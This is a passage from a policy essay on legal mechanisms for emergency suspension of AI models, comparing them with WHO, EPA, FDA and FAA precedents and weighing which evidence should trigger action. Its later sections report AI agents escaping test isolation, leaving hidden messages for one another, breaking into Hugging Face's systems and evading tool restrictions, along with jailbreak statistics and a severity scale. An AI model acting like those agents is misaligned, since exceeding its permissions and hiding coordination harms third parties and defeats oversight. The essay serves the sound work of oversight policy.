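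In WHO (2022), the transcript of that press conference, Tedros explained that the committee doesn't formally vote, because a vote would suggest that it makes the decision. Instead, the chair asks each member for their view. Tedros called the result "very, very close" and described himself as a tie-breaker, although one side had three more supporters than the other. WHO also said that the committee had given no advice for him to reject, because it had reached no consensus. Yet WHO had described the outcome of the June meeting as a consensus even though three members disagreed, so the published numbers are far more informative than the word "consensus".

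WHO (2022) sets out the arguments for and against declaring an emergency. Supporters argued that the outbreak met all three legal criteria and that nobody fully understood how the virus was spreading. Opponents argued that the disease was rarely severe, that 12 countries had most of the cases, and that some of those countries showed early signs of stabilizing. They also feared that a declaration would increase stigma against gay men and create unnecessary demand for vaccines. In the published arguments, opponents did not identify a legal criterion that the outbreak failed to meet.

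Lawrence Gostin, a specialist in health law, called the committee's position "baffling" because the criteria so clearly applied, according to *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency* (2022), a *Science* article republished by the HIV patients' organization EATG. People familiar with the meeting told *Science* that experts on mpox and on LGBT health mostly favoured a declaration, while generalists in global health opposed it. If so, a simple head count gave too little weight to the people who knew most about the subject. But specialists may also want more attention for their own field.

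The adviser model worked in July in that a named official heard both sides, took responsibility and explained himself in public. If the committee had decided by majority vote or held a veto, there would have been no declaration. But if Gostin was right about the criteria, the model probably failed in June, when Tedros accepted a doubtful reading of the law and the declaration was delayed by a month. The committee had endorsed every earlier PHEIC, and Mike Ryan, a senior WHO official, said in July that the Director-General always tries to agree with it. If an official always follows a committee's advice, the committee in effect has a veto, even if the law doesn't give it one.

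By October the committee agreed by consensus that mpox still met the criteria for an emergency, according to PAHO's *Third meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) (IHR) Emergency Committee* (2022). This is weak support for Tedros's original declaration, since continuing an emergency is an easier choice than starting one.

### Publishing names, votes and reasons

Members of the H1N1 committee disagreed about whether their names should be secret. Of the nine who answered the reviewers, five wanted WHO to publish the names and four did not. Mackenzie was strongly against publishing them. He had worked with WHO on SARS and remembered the pressure on experts from drug companies, makers of diagnostic tests and worried governments.

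The reviewers took that seriously but decided that secrecy had done more harm. They recommended keeping discussions confidential so that members could speak frankly, and thought this made openness about the members themselves more important. They wanted WHO to publish each person's name, background and relevant ties when it proposes to appoint them, and to invite public comment during a probationary period. They also recommended that WHO appoint an ethics officer and set clear rules on which conflicts disqualify someone and when it may make an exception to get rare expertise. WHO now publishes the names, and when an ethics officer asked every member and adviser at the mpox meeting about conflicts, none emerged.

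Publishing how each member voted is harder to justify in an emergency. It would let people see whether someone always sides with industry or with the government. But an AI researcher who votes to stop a model may later want a job at the company that made it, and one who votes to leave it running may fear blame if something goes wrong. WHO's compromise on mpox seems sensible. It published the vote totals and the reasons on each side, but no names. A law could require the individual votes to be published after a year or so, when the pressure has passed.

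When a committee publishes a split, governments or companies that don't want to act can quote the minority, but splits tend to come out anyway. Within two days of the mpox meeting, *Science* had learned about tense emails between the participants and which kinds of experts had taken each side. An official account of the disagreement is at least likely to be complete.

### Whether experts should weigh trade and politics

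Mullen and colleagues argue that committees should consider only the technical evidence on the three criteria, because the Regulations give them no authority to weigh political and social consequences and virologists have no special skill at it. If governments respond to declarations with harmful travel bans, they argue, WHO should deal with that separately. In 2019, a committee held back from recommending an emergency declaration for Ebola, partly because a declaration might have hurt the Congo. The legal scholar David Fidler called the committee's conduct "an abuse of its role", according to Pielke in *WHO Declarations of Public Health Emergencies Need to Better Use Expert Advice*.

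Social consequences can also be medical ones. If stigma keeps people with mpox away from clinics, the virus will spread further, and an epidemiologist may be the right person to say so. The Director-General must also consider possible interference with international traffic, so someone has to inform him about it. Some members of the H1N1 committee suggested separate groups of scientific and policy advisers.

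That suggestion fits AI well, because applying the formula for false and missed alarms takes different kinds of knowledge. Technical experts can estimate the probability that a jailbreak is dangerous and how much harm it could do. Hospitals and other users know better what they would lose if the model went offline. An official can then compare the risk with those losses. If officials ask a committee only whether to declare an emergency, its members also have to guess what users would lose.

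### Finding independent experts on AI

A few industry ties caused a lot of suspicion during the H1N1 pandemic, and the problem is much worse in AI. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them, and others own shares in those companies or depend on them for research funding. In June 2026, the people who knew the jailbreak best worked for Amazon, and the best-known outside opinion came from someone Anthropic had chosen.

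WHO asks its experts about personal, professional, financial, intellectual and commercial interests. An AI panel that excluded everyone with any of these would have few members, since most people in the field have taken a public position on how dangerous AI is. A more practical rule would exclude anyone with a financial interest in an AI developer and require members to disclose their other interests. Employees of the company under review and of its rivals could present evidence and answer questions, since the panel needs their knowledge, especially on whether a patch would work. They would leave before the discussion because they shouldn't help decide the outcome.

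Government employees can have conflicts too. Pielke found that national governments employed at least half of the 19 members of the Covid-19 committee. WHO forbids members to take instructions from governments, but a civil servant might know what a minister wants to hear without being told. A panel of defence officials would not have reassured people about the Anthropic order while the company was in court against the Pentagon.

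Secret evidence is another difficulty. Part of the case against Anthropic's models may have been a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, and officials could hardly have shown intelligence reports to experts without security clearance. The government could clear the panel's members in advance, but it could then keep its critics off the panel by denying them clearance. If only some members have clearance, the official ends up consulting part of the committee, as Chan did in 2009. The public would have to trust the cleared members' account of what they had read, so it would help if the panel at least published how many of them found the evidence convincing.

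### A standing panel or a new one each time

WHO picks a new committee from its roster for each event so that it can match the members to the disease, but finding and briefing people takes time. The H1N1 committee met within 48 hours, which the reviewers praised. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic came less than 24 hours after Amazon's first call, so a committee assembled at that speed would have met after the models were offline.

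A standing panel could be much faster because its members would already have declared their interests, received clearances and practised on invented cases. A few could be on call at any time. They would probably also apply the criteria more consistently. WHO chose different experts for different diseases, which may explain some of the contradictions that Mullen and colleagues found.

A standing AI panel could also have the right to meet on its own initiative and publish a warning, so that a hesitant official couldn't avoid awkward advice by never asking for it. The timing of past meetings suggests this would help. The committee on Ebola in West Africa recommended declaring an emergency at its first meeting, but that meeting took place more than four months after WHO's first public notice. The MERS committee first met about ten months after the first notification. Mackenzie told the reviewers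 that his committee "did not exist outside meetings" and could not call one itself.

The main risk of a fixed committee is that companies would know years in advance whom to court. Members would also need to be checked again for conflicts of interest whenever they changed jobs or took on consulting work. The committee might also lack the expertise a given case requires, since a panel that understands hacking may know little about biological weapons.

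A panel with a small permanent core, including at least one lawyer, could deal with most of these problems if it could call on a longer list of specialists who had already passed the same checks. The European Union and the United Nations already have scientific panels on AI. This new panel wouldn't need to run tests itself, because a government laboratory such as CAISI could run them and report the results. In the Friday case, three members on call could read the security firm's report and question the developer within a few hours, then tell the official how likely they thought it was that the jailbreak worked. If the official had to act before they finished, the full panel could review the order over the weekend and publish its opinion on Monday.

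## Laws that let an agency stop one product before a hearing

An emergency order against an AI model, unlike a public health declaration, would take one company's product away from its users. US officials have long been able to do this with pesticides, medicines and aircraft before hearing objections, within limits that Congress and the courts have set.

### Three ways to withdraw a pesticide

A company may sell a pesticide in the United States only if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it. The company has to show that the benefits outweigh the risks, and it keeps that burden of proof for as long as the pesticide is on the market. If the EPA later decides that the pesticide is too dangerous, section 6 of the federal pesticide law provides three procedures:

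- Cancellation is permanent, but the company can demand a full hearing first. The EPA assumes that this takes at least 18 months, according to an order in the Federal Register (2024). Hornstein (1993), in *Regulating Pesticides*, reported that such hearings had taken more than 1,000 days on average.
- Suspension, under section 6(c), keeps the pesticide off the market while cancellation is under way. The EPA must find an imminent hazard, meaning that the risks would probably outweigh the benefits during that time. The company has five days to request an expedited hearing, and if it does, sales continue until the EPA rules, which takes about four months.
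- An emergency order, also under section 6(c), takes effect at once. The EPA must find both an imminent hazard and an emergency that leaves no time for the expedited hearing. The order lapses unless the EPA gives notice within 90 days that it intends to cancel the registration.

Congress did not define "emergency". In *Dow Chemical Co. v. Blum* (1979), Judge Harvey, the first judge to review an emergency order, compared the order to a temporary restraining order, which a court can issue for a short time before fully hearing both sides. He held that an emergency exists if serious harm is substantially likely during the three or four months that an expedited hearing would take. He listed five factors: how serious the harm is, how soon it would come, how probable it is, what the public would lose without the product, and what information officials had when they decided. Three of these are essentially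 the terms in the formula for false and missed alarms.

After the EPA issues an emergency order, the company can get an expedited hearing, but only on whether there is an imminent hazard. It can also challenge the order directly in a federal district court. The judge may overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, or if the EPA didn't follow the required procedure.

### Weak science and forgotten raspberries

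The 1979 case concerned two weedkillers, 2,4,5-T and Silvex. Nine women near Alsea, Oregon, had blamed forest spraying for their miscarriages, but reviewers the EPA consulted found no proof of a link. The EPA then commissioned a larger study comparing six years of hospital records from sprayed and unsprayed areas. It found more miscarriages in the sprayed area, with a peak in June, two or three months after the heaviest spraying. The researchers warned that this was only a correlation. The EPA also had animal studies showing that a contaminant in both products was highly toxic to fetuses, and it banned most uses just before the March spraying season.

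Harvey thought some of the manufacturers' criticisms cast serious doubt on the Alsea study. For example, they argued that any link came from an unusual number of miscarriages in a single month, June 1976, which could have been chance. He still "reluctantly" upheld the EPA's reliance on the study because its results were at least suggestive and Congress had wanted dangerous pesticides removed quickly. The EPA had no comparable study of Silvex and relied partly on its chemical similarity to 2,4,5-T. Officials might reason the same way about two AI models with the same weights.

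The EPA did less well in 1986 with dinoseb, a pesticide that preliminary studies had linked to birth defects and male sterility. Its economists had about two weeks to estimate what farmers would lose without it on nearly 100 crops. They started with the biggest crops, ran out of staff when they got to peas and beans, and never assessed raspberries. Farmers in the Pacific Northwest had no effective substitute and expected to lose $39.2 million in a year.

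The farmers sued and won. Judge Kozinski, writing for a federal appeals court, agreed that the EPA's dinoseb order was arbitrary as it applied to their crops. The trial judge had accepted the evidence that dinoseb was dangerous, but the EPA had ignored the farmers' losses. It also had no reason to hurry, since the farmers would not spray for another six months.

The courts were therefore fairly tolerant of uncertain science, but they did not accept an agency's failure to consider the people who used the product. To issue an emergency order against an AI model, officials would need at least a rough list of who depends on the model and what they could use instead. Officials could prepare most of this list in advance, because it doesn't depend on which jailbreak someone finds.

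The dinoseb case also shows why users need someone to speak for them. Only manufacturers can demand the expedited hearing, so the farmers had no right to request it even though they had more to lose. Four manufacturers did demand it, and the hearing opened 13 days after the order, but they dropped their requests ten days later. In 1988 the EPA permanently cancelled dinoseb but allowed restricted use of existing stocks, and the court upheld that decision in *Northwest Food Processors Association v. Reilly*.

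### DCPA and eleven years of data requests

The EPA did not issue another emergency order for almost 40 years. On 6 August 2024, it suspended every product containing DCPA, a weedkiller used mainly on crops such as broccoli, cabbage and onions (EPA, 2024).

The main evidence was a study in rats. Fetuses had disturbed thyroid hormone levels when their mothers received 1 milligram of DCPA per kilogram of body weight a day, although ten times that dose had no thyroid effect on the mothers. In humans, such a disturbance before birth can permanently impair brain development and motor skills. The EPA estimated that some workers were getting as much as 2.42 milligrams per kilogram a day. The agency didn't have to find a child whom DCPA had harmed, which would have been almost impossible because nobody would connect a child's low IQ with a weedkiller the mother had handled years earlier.

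The only manufacturer, AMVAC, had already stopped selling DCPA in April 2024 and had proposed tighter rules for its use. The EPA accepted that the proposals would protect neighbours and people who worked in the fields after spraying. To protect the workers who mixed and sprayed the product, AMVAC suggested limiting how much each of them could handle in a day, which would have brought their exposure very close to the EPA's safety target. The EPA refused, mainly because nobody could check whether farms obeyed the limit. It also couldn't enforce AMVAC's halt in sales, and growers still had unknown amounts in storage, so it banned use as well as sale.

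When an AI developer promises to fix a jailbreak, officials also need some way to check that the fix works and that the company keeps it in place. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model resemble farmers' stored supplies of the weedkiller DCPA, except that the copies don't run out with use.

The EPA had requested the thyroid study and more than 20 others in 2013. The thyroid study was due in January 2016, but AMVAC didn't submit it until August 2022, four months after the EPA began proceedings to suspend DCPA over the missing data. The EPA published its risk assessment in May 2023. That August it suspended DCPA because other studies were still missing, and it lifted the suspension in November after AMVAC supplied enough data. It issued a public warning in April 2024 and the emergency order that August.

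The EPA estimated that an ordinary suspension begun in May 2023 would have taken about four months, even with a hearing. That process would have ended long before the EPA declared that there was no time for a hearing. The agency understandably spent much of the time in between negotiating with AMVAC, but the danger to pregnant workers was just as immediate in 2023. An agency can end up using an emergency power to make up for its own delay. The company then gets no hearing before the suspension, and the people at risk wait longer than they would have under the ordinary procedure.

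Three weeks after the order, EPA (2024) announced that DCPA's registrations would end permanently through voluntary cancellation, so the agency never had to defend its evidence at a cancellation hearing.

### A power the health secretary must use in person

If the health secretary, a cabinet member, finds that a drug poses an imminent hazard to public health, the secretary can suspend its approval immediately and must then offer the manufacturer an expedited hearing. The law forbids the secretary to delegate this decision, even to the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

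Joseph Califano was the first secretary to use the power, in July 1977, against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a dangerous build-up of lactic acid in the blood. The FDA's advisory committee had unanimously recommended its removal in October 1976. In April 1977 a consumer organization, the Health Research Group, petitioned Califano to act. The FDA held a public hearing in May, where the manufacturers spoke, and sent him its analysis in June and July.

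FDA staff estimated that phenformin was killing between four and 60 patients a month. The ordinary withdrawal procedure would take another six to 12 months, during which between 10 and 700 more people might die. Even by the low estimates, phenformin caused several times more deaths per patient than other widely used drugs with known fatal side effects.

Seven doctors and six patients sued, arguing that the data were too old for the hazard to be imminent and that new warning labels might be enough. Judge Corcoran refused to block the order. He held that an imminent hazard need not be a crisis, that the FDA had understood the size of the risk only after re-examining old data, and that Califano could reasonably conclude that new labels would work too slowly. He also rejected the claim that acting before a formal hearing violated the plaintiffs' right to due process.

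Califano gave doctors 90 days to move most patients to other treatments instead of stopping sales immediately, and he arranged limited supplies for the few who needed phenformin. At the FDA's estimated rate, between 12 and 180 people would have died during those 90 days if use had stayed constant, though it presumably fell. He accepted that risk because stopping a diabetes drug suddenly is dangerous too. Suddenly shutting down an AI model that runs part of a hospital's work could also be dangerous, and a law that allowed only an immediate shutdown would not let officials give the hospital time to replace it.

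### Why officials so rarely use these powers

The EPA also issued an emergency suspension of ethylene dibromide in 1983, according to the Genetic Literacy Project. That makes four known uses of the power by the EPA, and phenformin is the only well-known case for medicines. One reason suspensions are rare is that officials can often get much of what they want by threatening one. A company facing suspension may change its label or withdraw the product voluntarily. A later health secretary, Margaret Heckler, rejected a petition to ban two anti-inflammatory drugs because stronger labels were still an option, according to Pink Sheet's *PHENYLBUTAZONE/OXYPHENBUTAZONE LABELING REVISIONS REQUESTED BY HECKLER*.

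The pesticide law also makes suspension burdensome for the EPA. Hornstein pointed out that the agency must begin cancelling a pesticide in order to suspend it, so even a temporary measure can lead to two hearings. He recommended separating the two decisions and replacing the expedited hearing with written comments and quick court review, while keeping the emergency power for true emergencies. The defeat over dinoseb probably also made officials more cautious.

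For medicines, the ban on delegation is another obstacle, because FDA staff have to persuade a politician to take personal responsibility. This helps prevent casual use of the power. But if only one person can sign an AI order, nobody can issue one while that person is unreachable or has been persuaded by the developer to wait.

A more reassuring explanation is that drugs and pesticides are tested extensively before sale, so surprises are uncommon and the ordinary procedures are usually fast enough. That may well be true of most products, though DCPA is evidence against it. AI developers, however, can release a new model in the United States without any comparable approval. Officials might therefore need an emergency power over AI much more often than the record for pesticides and medicines suggests.

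### When other countries grounded the Boeing 737 MAX first

A Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A second 737 MAX, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The European Union and several other authorities banned the aircraft within days, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) repeated that it saw no safety problem (Palazzo and Whitley, *Boeing 737 Max Is Grounded Across the World*, 2019).

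The FAA had a respectable argument for waiting to ground the 737 Max. John Cox, a retired pilot and accident investigator, wrote that the agency was "right to wait" because nobody had shown that the two accidents had the same cause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA orders 737 Max planes grounded* (2019). Other regulators decided that two crashes of a new model within five months were enough to ground it before the cause was known.

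On 13 March the FAA reversed its position and grounded the planes. Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cited new evidence from the wreckage and better satellite data on the flight path, which showed similarities between the crashes that justified investigating a shared cause. Planes already in the air could land but not take off again, and airlines could get permits to move empty ones. The order had no end date. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court.

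The timing made the decision look political. Canada had banned the aircraft a few hours earlier, joining some 40 other countries (Miller and Gillies, 2019, *Boeing 737 Max 8s grounded in US, Canada after crashes*). President Trump called for the order a day after the FAA's acting head had found no basis for one (The Regulatory Review, 2019, *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX*). The new evidence was real, and Canada's transport minister had cited similar satellite data that morning, but outsiders couldn't tell how much the decision depended on that evidence rather than on pressure.

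Investigators later traced both crashes to the same flight-control software. Boeing had promised a software update for the following month, according to MIT Technology Review's *An emergency order has now grounded Boeing 737 Max jets*, but the FAA did not lift its order until November 2020, 20 months after issuing it. Officials should probably be sceptical when an AI company says its patch is nearly ready.

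Letting several regulators each act alone has the opposite effect to a committee with a veto. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each regulator acts in 90 per cent of dangerous cases and 20 per cent of harmless ones. If three regulators judge independently, all three will miss only one dangerous case in a thousand, but at least one will raise a false alarm in 49 per cent of harmless cases.

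Real regulators are less independent than that. In March 2019 they had much the same evidence and were watching one another, so the fortieth ban was much weaker evidence of danger than the first few. But foreign regulators had less reason than the FAA to protect an American manufacturer or defend the FAA's decision to certify the aircraft. Each could ban flights only in its own airspace or by its own airlines, which limited the damage a mistaken ban could do. The drawbacks were several days in which the same aircraft was legal in some places and illegal in others, and a risk that the remaining regulators would ban it just because others had.

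Foreign authorities could similarly block a hosted American model within their borders. If they were right about the hazard, their bans would put pressure on officials in Washington. But they couldn't force the developer to stop offering the model elsewhere, so someone in the United States would still need the power to do that.

### How the three powers compare

| Product | Who decides | Legal test | How soon a hearing follows | Known uses |
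|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides | Head of the EPA | Imminent hazard, and no time for a hearing first | After the order, if the manufacturer asks; 13 days later for dinoseb | 2,4,5-T and Silvex (1979), ethylene dibromide (1983), dinoseb (1986), DCPA (2024) |
| Medicines | Health secretary in person | Imminent hazard to public health | Expedited hearing after the order, with no fixed date in the law | Phenformin (1977) |
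| Aircraft | Head of the FAA | Air safety emergency that requires immediate action | The 2019 order offered no agency hearing, only review by an appeals court | Rare for a whole aircraft type; examples are the Boeing 787 (2013) and 737 MAX (2019) |

The 787 was the last new aircraft type the FAA had grounded before the MAX, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

All three tests allow officials to act on a risk of harm before anyone is hurt. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes a stricter test for AI, requiring a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before the government suspends public access to a model. That would guard against orders like the one in June 2026. Read literally, it would also force officials to wait until an attacker had used the jailbreak on several hospitals.

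### Where an AI model differs from a pesticide

A 2022 study of DCPA was still valid in 2024 because the chemical had not changed. A developer can change a model's weights or safeguards in an afternoon and keep the name, which can make a finding out of date before the hearing starts. The developer could also make a trivial change and claim that the order no longer applies. An order would therefore have to identify the model's version, its safeguards and the tools it can use, and state which changes require a new test. Aircraft are a better comparison because Boeing's software also changes, although the FAA has to approve the changes before airlines can rely on them.

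A general-purpose model also has far more uses than a pesticide. The EPA couldn't assess 100 crops in two weeks, and nobody could list everything people do with a popular chatbot. The EPA can ban a pesticide on one crop or in one region, and the U.S. Code requires it to consider restricting uses before it cancels a product. The AI equivalent is to block one kind of request, but a security engineer and a criminal may type the same words. Users might be able to switch to a rival model within minutes, which would make a false alarm less disruptive. But criminals can switch too, so stopping one model may also prevent less harm.

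The most serious difference is that there may be no agreed test of a model's safety. For DCPA, the EPA specified the study it wanted, found the highest dose with no effect on rat fetuses, and set its target for exposed workers 100 times lower. AMVAC could dispute the result, but everyone knew what the study measured. In June 2026 the two sides disagreed even about whether Amazon's finding was serious. The Atlantic Council wants the government to publish "the severity threshold separating a patchable bug from a national-security emergency". Publishing one would help, but someone must first devise the measurement, and a threshold based on hacking ability would not work for biological weapons.

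The EPA also gets much of its leverage from registration. Companies have to prove that their pesticides are acceptable, so the agency can suspend one merely because the company hasn't supplied the required studies, and it has done so repeatedly, according to Crowell & Moring's *EPA’s First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA* (2024). The United States doesn't register AI models, so the government has to find the evidence itself, often with the developer's voluntary help. A law could borrow this one part of the pesticide system by requiring developers to give a government laboratory access within a day of a credible report, and letting officials restrict a model whose developer refuses. Officials would then have to prove only the refusal, which is much easier than proving that the model was dangerous.

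## What evidence should be enough to act

Quick access to a suspect model helps officials only if they know what to look for, and so far nobody has told them. In a July 2025 study for the research organization RAND, Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for a loss-of-control emergency. They also reported that developers' safety policies differed on when to escalate a risk, and that experts disagreed about which abilities were dangerous and which warning signs mattered most. A year later, Anthropic wrote that governments also have no agreed standard for when to act on jailbreaks.

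An official has to judge how much more likely a report makes serious harm seem, then decide whether harm is likely enough to justify the order being considered.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Harm that has already happened is the most convincing evidence. If attackers have used a model to shut down two hospitals, officials don't need laboratory tests to show that the danger is real. They may still not know which model the attackers used, or whether the attackers could have managed without it. This evidence also comes too late to protect the first victims. The AI Kill Switch Act's possible triggers include ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), but others don't require anyone to be hurt.

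Testers can find a dangerous ability earlier. They might switch off a model's safeguards and discover that it can break into a well-defended network by itself. That result shows what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, but not whether anyone can. A reassuring result is weaker evidence than an alarming one, because models may behave differently in tests and testers may not have tried hard enough. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House decided not to release the framework publicly. Outsiders therefore can't tell which results would worry the government.

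A safeguard bypass shows that someone can get help the developer meant to block. It is a poor trigger for emergency action by itself, because nearly every model has some bypass and a law that treated any bypass as an emergency could be used against almost all of them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get a model to help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 it was 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts succeeded independently of one another, someone who made 50 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once with Astra and a 95 per cent chance with Neon. Gray Swan collects its attacks from public competitions, so an ordinary user would probably succeed less often.

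Evidence of a bypass should count for more if the bypass gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. In July 2026 the safety organization FAR.AI tried to break the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. If someone then found a bypass for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, suspending that model would prevent little harm unless it could do things that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro couldn't.

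A tip from a rival or an insider may arrive before any other evidence, but it proves the least. A rival has reasons to exaggerate, and an insider who may know about unpublished test results may have seen only part of them. Wasil and colleagues described a scenario in which worried employees could have warned the government but didn't know whom to contact or when anyone would take them seriously. They recommended a hotline staffed by people trained in AI emergencies, regular government interviews with developers' employees, and auditors stationed inside the companies. A tip should rarely be enough for an order, but a government laboratory can use it to decide what to test, and officials could reasonably demand a company's records in response.

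### The break-in at Hugging Face

Loss of control is the hardest kind of evidence to interpret, as the July 2026 incident at OpenAI illustrates. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company gave its models 898 hacking exercises on computers that were supposed to be isolated. There were 198 exercises that none of its models had ever solved. Agents that got stuck on these exercises rarely gave up. They left messages for one another on an internal software server, found a way onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers. Nobody had told them to attack anyone, and in some of their recorded reasoning they noted that the attack was probably unauthorized.

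The warning signs began two months earlier. An agent left the first message on 12 May, and in late May an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet use. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. Security staff repaired it, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. The people leading that response did not know how the agents had been communicating. By 11 July agents were running commands on Hugging Face's machines. Hugging Face announced an attack on 16 July, an alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the two the next day. It told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

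If officials had been able to see all of this as it happened, they would have seen a research model breaking the rules of a test in late May. That might have justified closer monitoring but hardly an emergency order. On 16 July they would have had clear evidence of harm but no suspect. By 21 July they would have known which models were responsible, but an order would have achieved the least then because OpenAI had already begun stopping the tests. The most useful time to act was probably after the crash on 4 July, when a rule requiring someone to find the cause before restarting the tests might have prevented the break-in.

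Early accounts of such an incident are also incomplete. Three days after the disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. On 31 July, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) noted that the agents had affected more outside organizations than OpenAI first reported. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, the same day that the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. An official who wanted to read both before acting would have had to wait five more weeks.

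OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It is strong evidence that current models with weak safeguards and a lot of computing power can do serious damage that nobody asked for. It is much weaker evidence about the products OpenAI sells, because the model most responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was running with fewer safeguards than customers get. An order against the public version of Sol would have been hard to justify on this evidence, but a law that applied only to models on the market would not have covered the internal model.

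### How slowly evidence reaches officials

On 18 July 2026, while OpenAI's agents were still uncontained, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form and indicated that it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October, a date that CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) confirms. The tip had gone to spam, so no detective had wasted time on it.

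Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its models had also used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of their tools. Some cases involved websites of federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and described the real-world impact as minimal. That assessment seems fair for the cases it described, but the public has to rely on Anthropic's account for much of this because the company withheld the organizations' names and some details to protect their systems.

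Although a false tip in a spam folder is not an emergency, the delay matters because governments depend mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring to detect a loss of control, as Somani and colleagues pointed out. Developers may report a serious incident faster than a minor one, and OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of tracing the attack, but they have to notice the incident first. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a fourth case, from January, which the company found only in August. It then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

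Even those four break-ins are ambiguous. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup made this untrue. A model that attacks a real company believing the attack is an exercise poses a different danger from one that knows the company is real, and would need a different remedy.

Officials get evidence sooner when they run the tests themselves than when they wait for a developer to tell them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access switched on and the usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere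 from 11 to 35 per cent, and the rate among ordinary customers might be far lower.

A law could require companies to report within a set time, such as 24 hours after discovering that their model has entered someone else's system. That deadline has no effect until the company discovers the intrusion, so the law would also need to require developers to keep records and search them regularly. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to Stan.

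### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The scale that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google would at least let companies and officials describe a jailbreak in the same terms. The draft that Anthropic published after restoring Fable 5 has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The letters stand for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level should be several times more serious than the one below it. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four points:

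- Capability gain, or how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The score is highest when it gives real experts a large advantage, and lower when an expert would have to sort good answers from bad ones.
- Breadth, or how many kinds of target and attack it works on. A jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
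- Discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain it. A public technique gets the full score, while one that a trusted researcher is keeping secret may get zero.

The sum of the scores determines the level, except that a jailbreak with no capability gain is always CJS-0. Reviewers can then raise the level, for example if a patch will take a long time, but they can't lower it.

Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it before anyone else, the jailbreak would have been severe. A jailbreak that gets a model to find it today scores zero because every security scanner already detects it.

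Scoring a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers could do with other models is the right way to measure what officials would achieve by stopping one model. But suppose five companies release models with the same dangerous ability, and someone finds a jailbreak for each. Each jailbreak might score close to zero because attackers could use the other four models, even though the public is in more danger than before. Officials would need to assess all five together. The scale also covers only hacking, and it would not have applied to the Hugging Face incident, because nobody jailbroke the models involved.

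Anthropic called its version an early draft and asked for criticism. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 10 November 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a rating system for jailbreaks modelled on CVSS, a widely used scale for software vulnerabilities. The system, which is still a proposal, grades the capability gained, the scope, and how easy the jailbreak is to deploy.

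The obvious objection is that the companies are drafting their own test. If Anthropic's disputed account of Amazon's findings in June is right, the jailbreak that took Anthropic's models offline would probably rate CJS-0 on the company's own scale. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that AI companies argue with outside researchers about severity, decide alone how quickly to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act on what researchers report. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies before release, so less established researchers may well get a worse reception.

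*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the government write the scale instead. The US standards agency NIST would set hazard levels for AI within six months, working with the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would check them against real incidents. The proposal is based on the system that sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards. A government scale would be more independent and much broader, but an official couldn't use a hazard level for a whole model to judge how bad a particular new jailbreak was.

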